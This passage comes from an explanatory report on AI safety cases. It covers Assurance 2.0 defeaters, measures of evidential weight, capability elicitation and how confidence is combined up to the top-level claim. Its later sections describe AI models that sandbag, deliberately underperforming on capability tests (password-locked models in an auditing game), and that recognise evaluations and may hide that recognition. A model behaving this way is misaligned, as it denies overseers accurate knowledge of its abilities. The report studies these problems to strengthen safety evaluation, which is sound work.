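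Developers want their case to succeed, so they are poorly placed to do all the searching for flaws. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving the search to people inside and outside the company who have that as their job. They compare this to a trial, where the lawyers on each side are biased but the court hears both.

### The stricter standard of Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers judge whether the argument is sound, search for defeaters and examine the doubts that remain. They may also calculate a probability, but only after finding the argument sound.

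Every step from subclaims to a higher claim should be deductive, meaning that the higher claim must be true if the subclaims and side claim are true. Many safety cases also use inductive steps, where the subclaims only make the higher claim likely. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the gap in such a step could hide a safety flaw. If the subclaims don't guarantee the higher claim, either the reasoning is wrong or something is missing. The author should find out which and state any missing part as a side claim. An author who hasn't found it yet can add a side claim that amounts to "something missing here", which stays in the diagram without support until somebody fixes it.

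The seven-day step passes this test because of its side claim about delays. Software can check part of an argument's validity by confirming that the diagram is connected, has a single top-level claim and ends in evidence or stated assumptions. People still have to judge whether the premises are true and look for flaws that a tidy diagram can hide, such as a word that changes its meaning. Barrett and colleagues give the example of "uplift", the help a model gives to attackers, which an author might define more strictly near the top of the argument than at the bottom.

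The steps from evidence to leaf claims are different, because no log can prove that the monitoring will catch the next attack. At these steps, reviewers decide whether the evidence is strong enough to treat the claim as true.

Bloomfield and Rushby set a standard for the whole argument they call indefeasibility. Reviewers must be confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. They need not be certain, and some doubts can remain if somebody has examined them and concluded that they would not matter. The standard also gives developers a stopping point.

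Reviewers can't examine a doubt that nobody has thought of, so they have to rely on having searched well for doubts. This is reasonable for conventional systems such as flight control software, where Bloomfield and Rushby expect the developers to understand almost completely how the system works. It is much less reasonable for novel cyberattacks, which nobody can foresee.

### What an open doubt does to the claims above it

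In Assurance 2.0, anyone who doubts part of the argument can attach a defeater to it. Until somebody resolves the defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported. An open defeater on detection therefore leaves the seven-day claim unsupported, along with the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks and the top-level claim that it poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The subclaims about revision and removal and the branch on conventional attacks keep their support, but they cannot restore support to the claims above detection. Under the Baconian count, the seven-day claim still had 30/31 with the same doubt open.

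An unsupported claim can still be true. Suppose the subclaim that detection takes one day is false, and it takes two. If revision then takes four days and removal takes one, the total is still seven. Inferring that a conclusion is false because one of its premises is false is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. So even proof that a subclaim is false only makes the claims above it unsupported.

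If somebody refutes the defeater, the claims regain their earlier status. The objection stays on file, which may save a later reviewer from raising it again. If investigation confirms the defeater, Bloomfield and Rushby call it "sustained", and the developer has to change the argument or the system. The claims above a defeater look the same in the diagram whether it is open or sustained, so a manager has to check which it is before deciding whether to pay for more investigation or for repairs.

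Assurance 2.0 also allows eliminative arguments. An author can attach an "exact" defeater, which states the opposite of a claim, and then establish the claim by refuting the defeater. For instance, the author might try to establish "the system is safe" by refuting "the system is unsafe".

The rule for open defeaters avoids the dilution problem of the Baconian score, but it lets a frivolous doubt block the top-level claim as completely as a fatal one until somebody answers it. Companies therefore need a way to decide which doubts to investigate first, and a way to proceed when they cannot remove a doubt.

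### Doubts that a developer accepts

A developer can mark a defeater as a residual doubt, meaning one it has chosen to tolerate. Reviewers then ignore the doubt when they judge whether the argument is sound, so the developer must first show that ignoring it is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely this decision is to be wrong and what the worst consequences would be. The resulting risk must fall below a threshold, and they sort doubts by comparing each doubt's risk with that threshold.

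A significant doubt exceeds the threshold by itself, so the developer has to remove or reduce it. A minor doubt falls below the threshold but might exceed it in combination with others. For example, a person has to judge any question that a code analysis tool cannot settle, and ten such judgements might be acceptable in a case, but not 100. A group of minor doubts is manageable if their number and combined risk stay below the threshold. Doubts are negligible if even a large number of the same kind would pose little risk, as with a tool's warnings about programming style. The finished safety case may contain only negligible doubts and manageable minor ones.

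Barrett and colleagues tried to apply this to detection. They think a defeater against the monitoring evidence would probably be sustained, which alone would defeat the top-level claim. To see how the rest of the method would work, they assumed that the monitoring eventually finds every novel attack but sometimes takes longer than a day, and they treated the resulting doubt as minor.

Even then, someone has to estimate how likely such an attack is and how much harm it would do before anyone noticed. Assurance 2.0 provides no method for this. The company chose monitoring because it could not assess novel attacks in advance, but it has to make that same assessment to accept a doubt about the monitoring. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience instead, which would mean arguing that the harm would stay tolerable even if an attack went unnoticed for a while. They also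 propose a new category, contextual doubt, for matters outside the developer's control.

Their assumption that late detection is a minor doubt is optimistic. The three limits add up to exactly seven days, so any delay in detection breaks the seven-day claim unless another step finishes early. The company would do better to change the claim, for example by allowing three days for detection and nine overall, and then argue that nine days of damage would be tolerable. Goodenough and colleagues give similar advice about a system that sometimes fails in the cold. The developer can either fix the fault or tell people not to use the system below freezing and narrow the claim to match.

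### What a useful record of a doubt contains

All these methods depend on someone writing the doubt clearly enough for another person to act on it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, found that some published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." They drew 16 criteria for a good record from a review of 46 papers and turned them into a standard form. The form has an identifier, version, date and status, followed by sections for what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised and reviewed it, when it arises, where in the system it applies and how the developer is dealing with it.

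One of their examples is a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight and has to avoid other aircraft. The claim is that the drone reliably identifies nearby hazards. The defeater is that its radar, cameras and radio receiver sometimes disagree, so the drone may switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The reason given under "why" is that the safety case relied on several sensors being more reliable than one, whereas badly calibrated sensors can reinforce each other's errors. Under "how", the card lists limits that keep the camera from pointing near the sun. It also notes that some drones cannot use this fix and that a risk of missing other aircraft remains.

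With all of this on one card, a reviewer can easily see that pointing the camera away from the sun is too narrow a fix. The card also lists radar clutter and partly hidden obstacles as causes of the disagreement, and the fix would help with neither. A log entry that read "sensor disagreement, fix proposed" would not have had enough detail to show this.

A card for the detection doubt might contain the following:

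| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | Attackers may hide a novel attack for more than a day. This affects the detection subclaim and every claim above it. |
| Why | The seven-day limit leaves no room for delay. The log shows only attacks that the monitoring caught, so the argument assumes that it missed very few. |
| Who | Raised by an outside security specialist; reviewed by the incident team |
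| When | At any time after release, and again after each change to the model or the monitoring |
| Where | Incident monitoring |
| How | Hire outsiders to attack the system by unfamiliar methods. This will not cover methods that they fail to think of, and the size of the remaining risk is unknown. |
| Status | Open |

The "who" section helps readers judge how good the search was, but it cannot show which doubts the searchers left out. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company documents many small doubts and omits or plays down the serious ones, so that its safety case looks more thoroughly tested than it is. They suggest third-party assessment and formal completeness criteria as possible safeguards. They have published cards for a range of systems but have not yet run a study with users, so nobody knows whether the cards help reviewers catch more flaws.

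## How far evidence should move belief in a claim

The 0.6 for detection in the cyber example is a reviewer's estimate after seeing the monitoring evidence. It does not show how much the evidence changed that estimate. Two reviewers who initially gave detection within a day a 10% and a 59% chance could both end at 60%, but the evidence would have raised the first estimate by 50 percentage points and the second by only one.

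P(C) is belief in a claim C before seeing the evidence E, and P(C|E) is belief afterwards. The weight of the evidence is how much it changes belief. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to consider this weight as well as P(C|E), since P(C|E) may be high only because P(C) was already high.

### Measures of weight

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

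P(E|C) / P(E|not C)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence has no weight, and a ratio below 1 means that it counts against the claim. Multiplying the prior odds (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false) by the ratio gives the updated odds. The first reviewer went from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 3 to 2, which takes a ratio of 13.5. The second needed a ratio of only about 1.04, so the two reviewers disagree sharply about the strength of the evidence for detection even though they agree about detection itself.

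People tend to neglect the bottom half of the ratio. *Assurance 2.0* gives the example of a test oracle, which testers use to judge whether a test result is correct. The evidence that the oracle is sound is that it worked well on the previous version of the system. This seems strong only if one overlooks that the requirements have changed slightly since then. An oracle that mishandles the new requirements would have had the same good record, so the record is no evidence that the oracle handles them correctly.

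Three measures of weight are in common use:

- Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The statistician I. J. Good developed it from wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing. It measures how well the evidence separates the claim from its opposite.
- Keynes's measure is log(P(C|E)/P(C)), the logarithm of the factor by which belief rose.
- Eells's measure is P(C|E) − P(C), the number of percentage points by which belief rose.

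All three measures are zero for irrelevant evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. But they can rank the same evidence differently, as an example from software testing shows.

### A software test that adds little

Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a team that tests software to find out whether it is correct. The team is 99% sure that the specification is right. The software has a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is right and a 50% chance if the specification is wrong. Before any test, the team's belief that the software is correct is therefore (0.99 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.5), or about 98.5%.

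The oracle comes from the same specification and may also be faulty. In the model, a correct system passes the tests 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33.07% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore about 3, which raises the odds that the system is correct from 66 to 1 to 197 to 1, and belief from about 98.5% to 99.49%. A manager who saw only the 99.49% might think the testing was excellent, but nearly all of that confidence existed before the tests, which a third of incorrect systems would pass.

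A failed test is much stronger evidence. Failure is about 45 times more likely if the system is incorrect than if it is correct, but the team would still be 59% sure that the system was correct because the team was so sure beforehand.

Here is what the same pass does to three different starting beliefs, using logarithms to base 10:

| Belief before | Belief after a pass | Eells | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
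| 98.5% | 99.5% | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 25% | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Good's measure is the same whatever the starting belief, because the test is the same. Eells's measure of the pass is highest for someone who starts at 50%, and Keynes's is highest for someone who starts at 10%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the measures to agree when evidence is strong, and they see some value in asking experts for more than one, since each makes the experts think about a different question.

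The team could improve the test by first requiring a testable specification, meaning one from which tests are likely to reveal errors. The share of incorrect systems that pass then falls from 33.07% to 13.33%, and the likelihood ratio rises to about 7.5. Belief after a pass becomes 99.85%, which cuts the remaining doubt to less than a third of its earlier level. Part of that gain comes before anyone runs a test, because a wrong specification is less likely to be testable. Belief therefore starts at 98.9%. A failure also becomes more informative and leaves the team only 36% sure that the system is correct.

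Bloomfield and Rushby made up the inputs and call them unrealistic. One input also seems to be a misprint. They list a 30% chance that an incorrect system passes when the oracle is bad, which would give about 14% false passes overall, but their published results fit a figure of about 86%. The example is still useful for finding the weak spot, an unchecked oracle that everyone relied on.

Barrett and colleagues found no threshold in Assurance 2.0 for how much weight is enough, and presume that it depends on the system and the stakes. Bloomfield and Rushby do discuss one case, in which an expert goes from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9). They call it "rather lukewarm" because Keynes's measure is only 0.26. That seems harsh, because belief that starts at 0.5 can at most double, so Keynes's measure could not have exceeded 0.30. The likelihood ratio is 9, three times that of the software test.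 A company that wants to set a minimum weight would do better to use the likelihood ratio, which isn't lower just because people already believed the claim.

People may also report weight when asked for a probability. In a well-known experiment, subjects read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most rated "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", though the first can't be true unless the second is. Bloomfield and Rushby favor the explanation that the subjects were judging which statement the description supports better. If so, an expert who gives 0.9 for a subclaim may mean only that the evidence strongly supports it.

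### Choosing a second item of evidence

Passing a second round of tests is much weaker evidence that a system is correct than passing the first. If an incorrect system has already passed once, the most likely explanation is a bad oracle, which will probably pass it again. Under the figures that fit the published results, an incorrect system that passed one round would pass a similar second round about 78% of the time, so the second pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, compared with 3 for the first.

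The ratio for a second item, E2, has to take the first, E1, into account:

P(E2|C and E1) / P(E2|not C and E1)

A second piece of evidence, E2, adds a lot of support beyond the first, E1, when someone who already knew about E1 would expect E2 if the claim were true but be surprised by it if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest following tests with static analysis, which doesn't use the oracle that judges whether test outputs are correct, so a bad oracle can't explain a good result from the analysis.

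Barrett and colleagues apply this to the detection subclaim. The company might watch for novel attacks by analyzing chat groups on the dark web and by sharing intelligence with other companies' security teams. They suggest that the less the two sources' findings overlap, the more diverse the sources are and the more weight they add. They are right that having both is valuable, but little overlap is also evidence against the claim that monitoring catches every attack. Suppose each source found 20 attacks and only two appeared in both. If the sources work independently, each is catching about a tenth of the attacks, so there were around 200 and the company missed most of them.

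### From a failed test to a missing ability

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the use of evidence into two steps. The first uses the evidence to support a claim about something measured, and the second goes from that claim to one about something useful. They illustrate the danger in the second step with American warplanes in the Second World War. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to be a reason to put more armor on the fuselage. Abraham Wald realized that the figures came only from planes that had survived. Most planes hit in the engine had not come back, so the engine needed the armor.

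The other branch of the cyber template, on conventional attacks, takes the same two steps. One of its claims is that the system did not score above an apprentice-level baseline on a set of hacking tasks. Barrett and colleagues would give this a probability of 1, since it restates the test result. The useful claim is that the system lacks the ability to help attackers. By the standard in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), this has to hold even if the system were motivated to help them and nothing prevented it. That claim is much stronger than the test result, and it depends on three things.

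First, the test has to measure the ability in question. Results on short puzzles may be weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a long attack on a company's network. Second, the testers have to draw out everything the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. They may need to give it better instructions, software tools, further training or more time. Third, the result has to hold in deployment, where users may have more money and patience than the testers and may discover techniques unknown at the time of the test.

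In this example with invented numbers, a reviewer starts with 50% belief that a model lacks some ability, and the model then fails a test for it. A model without the ability would fail 98% of the time. A capable model would fail 5% of the time through bad luck, but there is also a 30% chance that elicitation was too weak to reveal its ability and a 10% chance that it deliberately underperformed. If these two problems never occur together and either one guarantees failure, a capable model fails with probability 0.30 + 0.10 + (0.60 × 0.05), or 43%.

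| What can make a capable model fail | Chance that it fails | Likelihood ratio | Belief in inability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck only | 5% | 19.6 | 95% |
| Bad luck, weak elicitation (30%) and deliberate underperformance (10%) | 43% | 2.3 | 70% |
| The same, with weak elicitation cut to 10% | 24% | 4.1 | 80% |
| Bad luck and weak elicitation (10%) | 14.5% | 6.8 | 87% |

A developer who considered only bad luck would report 95% when the evidence justified 70%. If weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance affect every run, a second failure would raise the 70% by only about one percentage point. A success would be 28 times more likely from a capable model than from an incapable one, and would reduce belief in inability to about 3%. Capability tests are therefore much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is not.

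These figures cover only the first two steps. If the reviewer is 90% sure that a model without the ability in the laboratory would also lack it in users' hands, the 87% in the last row becomes about 78%.

### How much weak elicitation can hide

The 30% figure was invented, but recent experiments show that the way testers run a model can greatly change the result. *AISI's More compute, more capability* (2026) varied the limit on how many tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes) a model could use on each task. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed as many as 50 million. With a smaller budget, each of those tasks would have counted as a failure.

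The researchers also estimated time horizons, meaning the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the most advanced models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about two hours to 14 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these often matter most to a safety case. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

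Suppose a model fails a ten-hour hacking task with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Even a model that could do the task with more tokens would probably fail, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the failure barely supports the claim that the model can't do the task. The same failure with 50 million tokens would support that claim much more strongly.

If scores are still rising when the test stops, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks and found no plateau as the token budget rose. On a health benchmark, however, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget, perhaps because models gain most when they can check their own work, as they can by running code. *How Inference Compute Shapes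 Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the rules of a test can create a plateau, for example by giving a model no way to use the extra tokens, so even a plateau needs careful interpretation.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends about as much elicitation as a motivated bad actor would carry out, but acknowledges that further improvement is always possible and that the right amount is an open question. A developer can at least state what elicitation it tried. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a capability claim that leaves this out is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". A test can support the claim that a model cannot carry out an attack with 50 million tokens and a given set of tools, which is narrower than the claim that it cannot carry out the attack at all. The safety case then needs a separate argument that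 attackers won't spend more, which becomes harder to make as tokens get cheaper.

### When a model underperforms on purpose

Sandbagging is when a model hides its abilities during a test. Giving the model more tokens or better instructions may not reveal them, which makes sandbagging different from weak elicitation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could catch it. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to work out which were sandbagging. The first team had trained two of the models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the first team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the second team.

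The investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but they classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly classified all three harmless models as sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. In this experiment, a suspicious-looking transcript was not good evidence of sandbagging.

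Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models to full performance. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a serious drawback for someone trying to catch sandbaggers, but it matters much less to someone assessing an inability claim, who needs to know what the model can do rather than why it failed earlier.

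This makes a retest after training a good second item of evidence. In the earlier illustration, belief in inability was 70% after the first failure. If training would reveal the ability in 80% of the capable models that had failed, failing the retest would have a likelihood ratio of about 4.9 and raise that belief to 92%. Repeating the original test raised it by only one percentage point.

The 80% may be optimistic. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for their own reasons. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, and only one team investigated them. Training on tasks where the models were not sandbagging did not work, so evaluators need correct answers to the kind of task they are testing. The investigators could get these answers from a stronger model, but evaluators of the world's most capable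 model would have to write their own.

It is harder to say how often models sandbag without such training. In December 2025 AISI reported that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that there was no evidence yet of them doing it spontaneously. This is a reason to keep the 10% in the illustration low, but not to set it to zero, because the investigators did badly at spotting sandbagging that they knew might be there.

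### Whether models can tell that it is a test

A model that sandbags only during tests has to recognize them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can do this. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked each model whether a transcript came from a test. They chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because a question that worked well with one model could work badly with another. A transcript's score was the share of answers that identified it as a test.

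The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5, and a value of 0.89 doesn't mean that the model spots 89% of tests. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025) found values up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents, but the two sets of transcripts differ too much for a direct comparison.

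Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly because mentioning evaluation in the question may make a model more likely to answer "test". AUROC depends only on how the transcripts are ranked, so it doesn't change if this effect is equal for all of them. Another bias was harder to remove. Models rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, whichever model did the rating, and the identity of the writer accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. The real transcripts came from public sources, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

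They treat their result as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked probably won't do so by itself. But this assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. A model willing to hide its abilities might also hide that it had recognized the test, so the bound is least reliable when a model may be hiding abilities, which is also when it matters most for a claim that the model lacks them.

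How often a model mentions being tested while it works is a lower bound on how often it recognizes a test, because it can recognize one without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later on.

Test recognition weakens the evidence from a failed test only if a capable model might also respond by underperforming. The 10% for sandbagging in the illustration could come from an 80% chance of recognizing the test and a one in eight chance of then underperforming. EvalDetectBench provides evidence about the first probability but not the second. A model that recognizes a test could also use that knowledge to cheat and appear more capable than it is.

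*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists test recognition, the possibility that a model can tell it is being tested, as an open defeater in an example safety case. The paper rates the impact as high for the inability branch but says the defeater does not apply to the branches that rely on controlling the model. Another entry in the list is that two of the inability claims rely on the same evaluation method. A model that recognized one of those tests might well recognize the other, so its failure on the second test would add little evidence of inability. External reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case have likewise objected that it relies almost exclusively on behavioral tests.

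## Combining confidence from the evidence up to the top-level claim

Once reviewers have a probability for every leaf claim and side claim, they can calculate how much confidence the claims above them deserve. The result depends on how the argument combines these claims. For example, the same two probabilities give much lower confidence when both subclaims must be true than when either is enough.

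In the cyber example, if any part of the argument fails, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect the company to take the system offline within seven days.

### Multiplying the parts

The probability that two claims A and B are both true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

where P(B|A) is the probability of B if A is true. If learning that A is true wouldn't change anyone's belief in B, the claims are independent and P(B|A) is just P(B). The product rule extends this to any number of independent claims by multiplying all their probabilities together. Barrett and colleagues apply it to the seven numbers in the fragment:

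- Detection: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- Revision: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- Removal: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- Seven-day claim: 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.17

The final 0.8 is for the side claim that the steps follow one another without delay. Each of the seven parts is more likely than not to hold, but the chance that they all hold is only about 17%.

This figure is a minimum for confidence in the seven-day claim. Barrett and colleagues treat it as the actual confidence because they assume that the claim is true only if every part of the argument holds. But a real shutdown might succeed even if the shutdown drill was unrepresentative, and multiplying 0.8 by 0.7 for removal leaves out that possibility. If a shutdown had a 50% chance of success in that situation, confidence in removal would be (0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.5), or 0.71 instead of 0.56, and the seven-day figure would rise to 22%.

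### Adding the doubts

The product rule also assumes that the steps are independent, which is questionable here. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget and people may support monitoring, revision and removal, so a problem with one step makes problems with the others more likely.

A more cautious rule avoids the assumption by adding up doubts, where the doubt in a claim is one minus the confidence in it. The argument fails if any part fails, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the parts' separate probabilities of failure. Adams and Levine (1975) state the general result that if a conclusion follows from its premises, the doubt in the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the doubts in the premises. Safety engineers call this the sum-of-doubts bound.

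In the cyber example, the doubts are 0.4 and 0.2 for detection, 0.1 and 0.1 for revision, 0.2 and 0.3 for removal, and 0.2 for the joining side claim. They total 1.5. Subtracting this from 1 gives −0.5, but a probability can't be negative, so the lower bound is 0. The seven numbers by themselves therefore guarantee no confidence in the seven-day claim, though it may still be true. The chance that every part holds cannot be higher than 0.6, the probability of the least likely part. It could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, depending on how the doubts are related.

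Barrett and colleagues make a slip when they derive the bound. They write that the doubts add up exactly if they are independent, and they later list independence among the assumptions behind the bound. In fact the bound holds however the doubts are related, and it is exact when they are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two of the claims can be false together. Two claims held at 90% each show the difference:

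| How the two doubts are related | Chance that both claims are true |
|---|---|
| The claims are never false together | 80% |
| The doubts are independent | 81% |
| The claims are always false together | 90% |

The doubts add up to 20%, which gives the 80% in the top row. If the claims are independent, both will be false 1% of the time. Adding the doubts counts that 1% twice, so the true figure is slightly higher, at 81%. The paper's mistake doesn't affect its results, but a reader who believed it might stop using the bound after learning that the claims were related, which is when the bound is most useful.

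### Why 95% confidence needs 99.3% in each part

Suppose a decision-maker wants 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. The doubts can then total at most 5%. Split equally among seven parts, that allows about 0.7% doubt in each, so each part needs about 99.3% confidence. The product rule gives almost the same answer, 99.27%, which is the seventh root of 0.95.

The two rules agree because unlikely failures rarely happen together if they are independent, so it makes little difference whether they can. Only strongly related doubts would make the task easier. If all seven parts always failed together, 95% confidence in each would be enough.

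Sharing the doubt equally also keeps the highest confidence required in any one part as low as possible. If the company could reach only 97% for one part, the other six would need about 99.7% each. If one part stayed at 95%, the rest would have to be certain.

To meet this target, the example's doubts would have to fall thirtyfold, from a total of 1.5 to 0.05. Barrett and colleagues think that 99.3% would be extremely hard to reach for any of these claims, which depend on how attackers and company staff will behave. The fragment is also only a small part of the full safety case, so 95% confidence in the top-level claim would require even higher confidence in each part.

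Real safety cases are much larger. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) found an average of 110 items of evidence in six published cases, ranging from 54 to 165. If a conclusion depended on 110 independent items, 95% confidence in it would require about 99.95% confidence in each.

### Accepting every premise and doubting the conclusion

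Suppose a safety case depends on 100 independent claims and a reviewer has 99% confidence in each. The reviewer could reasonably accept each claim on its own. But the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%, so the reviewer should also expect at least one to be false.

Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after an imaginary author who stands by every statement in a book but apologizes in the preface for the mistakes the book must contain. Both attitudes are reasonable, because the author has good grounds for each statement but also knows that long books nearly always contain errors.

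If 100 lottery tickets are on sale and exactly one will win, you can be 99% sure that any particular ticket will lose, but certain that they won't all lose. The 100 doubts of 1% add up to exactly 1, so the sum-of-doubts bound on confidence that every ticket will lose is 0. That is the correct answer here because only one ticket can win, which makes the doubts mutually exclusive. At the other extreme, if a single fault would make all 100 claims in the safety case false, and nothing else could make any of them false, confidence in the whole set would be 99%, the same as confidence in each claim.

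As Adams and Levine note, the lottery paradox depends on the number of premises. With two premises at 99%, the conclusion can't fall below 98%. Well-supported premises therefore guarantee a well-supported conclusion in a short argument, but not in a long one.

This matters for Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers treat a leaf claim as true once its evidence is strong enough. A reviewer could check 100 leaf claims, find nothing wrong, judge the argument sound, and still have good reason to expect an error somewhere. Checking each claim again to the same standard would not help much. The developer would have to raise confidence in the individual claims well above 99%, or change the argument so that its conclusion no longer depends on all of them.

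### Why Assurance 2.0 gave up both rules

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both the product rule and the sum-of-doubts bound in earlier work, which is where Barrett and colleagues got them. In a December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a new method and explain why they no longer recommend either rule for general use. Both rules always gave very low confidence in the top-level claim, and the structure of the argument hardly affected the result.

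Suppose the 100 claims at 99% formed two independent arguments of 50 claims each, either of which would establish the conclusion. Each argument would have about a 61% chance of holding, and the chance that at least one held would be 84%, whereas multiplying all 100 numbers would still give 37%.

The product rule can also give a worse argument a higher score. Deleting the side claim about delays from the cyber example raises the result from 17% to 22%, even though the seven-day conclusion doesn't follow without it. Barrett and colleagues noticed that adding any claim that is less than certain lowers the total, so a more thorough safety case tends to score worse. The older method let reviewers correct such results by hand, but Barrett and colleagues objected that these adjustments were subjective and made assessments hard to reproduce.

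In the new method, reviewers still check first that the argument is sound, which requires every subclaim to be true. They then consider why the author included each subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby picture a rectangle containing all the ways in which the parent claim might be false. Each subclaim removes some of these concerns, and confidence in the parent claim is the share removed by at least one subclaim. For two subclaims, A and B, this is

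confidence in parent = confidence in A + confidence in B − overlap

The overlap is the share of concerns that both subclaims remove, which would otherwise count twice. Estimating it is the hard part. If confidence in each subclaim is 49%, the result could be almost anything from 49% to 98%:

| Overlap between the subclaims | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| As much as independence would produce | 74% |
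| Complete | 49% |

Reviewers multiply the result by their confidence in the side claim. They can also reduce the result if the step from the subclaims to the parent claim is uncertain. In one example with a single subclaim, confidence is 0.8 in the subclaim, 0.95 in the step and 0.9 in the side claim, so confidence in the parent claim is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.68. Reviewers can leave out residual doubts they have judged negligible, or include their confidence that a doubt will have no effect as another factor.

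Bloomfield and Rushby's revised report, posted in March 2026, still presents the calculation as an addition to the main tests, which are soundness and the search for defeaters.

### Diverse and contained support

Subclaims give diverse support when they address the same concerns by different methods. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that software contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run in operation, such as leftover debugging code. A fault might cause such code to run, with unpredictable results, so the developer looks for it by both testing and static analysis.

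If the two methods are independent, static analysis removes the same share of the concerns that testing removed as it does of all concerns. The overlap is therefore the product of the two confidences. Substituting this into the formula and rearranging gives a simple rule:

doubt in parent = doubt in A × doubt in B

If testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and static analysis gives 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%. Their product is 0.5%, so confidence in the claim is 99.5%. The product rule would give 85.5%, which wrongly implies that adding static analysis to testing lowers confidence in the claim.

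The 99.5% depends on a side claim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. If reviewers are only 90% confident of that, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in the side claim is low.

But 89.5% is below the confidence that either method provided alone. If the only problem is that testing and static analysis overlap more than expected, the developer still has the 95% from testing. Allowing for that gives (0.9 × 99.5%) + (0.1 × 95%), or about 99%. Multiplying by the side claim makes sense only if the parent claim would have no support were the side claim false, for example if someone had run both checks on the wrong version of the software. An author should therefore state these two kinds of condition in separate side claims.

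Contained support is the extreme case of overlap, in which one subclaim removes only concerns that the other has already removed. The overlap then equals the smaller confidence, and the formula reduces to

confidence in parent = the larger of the two confidences

If confidence in the two subclaims is 95% and 90%, the combined confidence is 95%, so the weaker subclaim adds nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby see no reason to build an argument this way, but taking the higher figure gives a safe minimum for diverse support when nobody can show that the methods are independent. If the methods fail together at least as often as independent methods would, the combined confidence lies between 95% and 99.5%, the figure for independent methods.

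The company in the cyber example might add a second way of detecting novel attacks. If each method alone justified 60% confidence and the two were independent, the doubt would fall from 40% to 16%, and the seven-day figure would rise from 17% to 24%. But an attacker who hides well enough to escape one method may well escape the other. If the second method caught only attacks that the first also caught, confidence in detection would stay at 60%.

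### Partitioned support

Support is partitioned when each subclaim covers a separate set of circumstances. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a system that faces two hazards. They divide the argument into hazard 1 alone, hazard 2 alone, and everything else, including both hazards at once. Confidence in each subclaim applies only to its own part, so they weight it by that part's share of the total concern:

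| Part | Share of the concern | Confidence within the part | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard 1 alone | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Hazard 2 alone | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
| Everything else | 10% | 80% | 8% |

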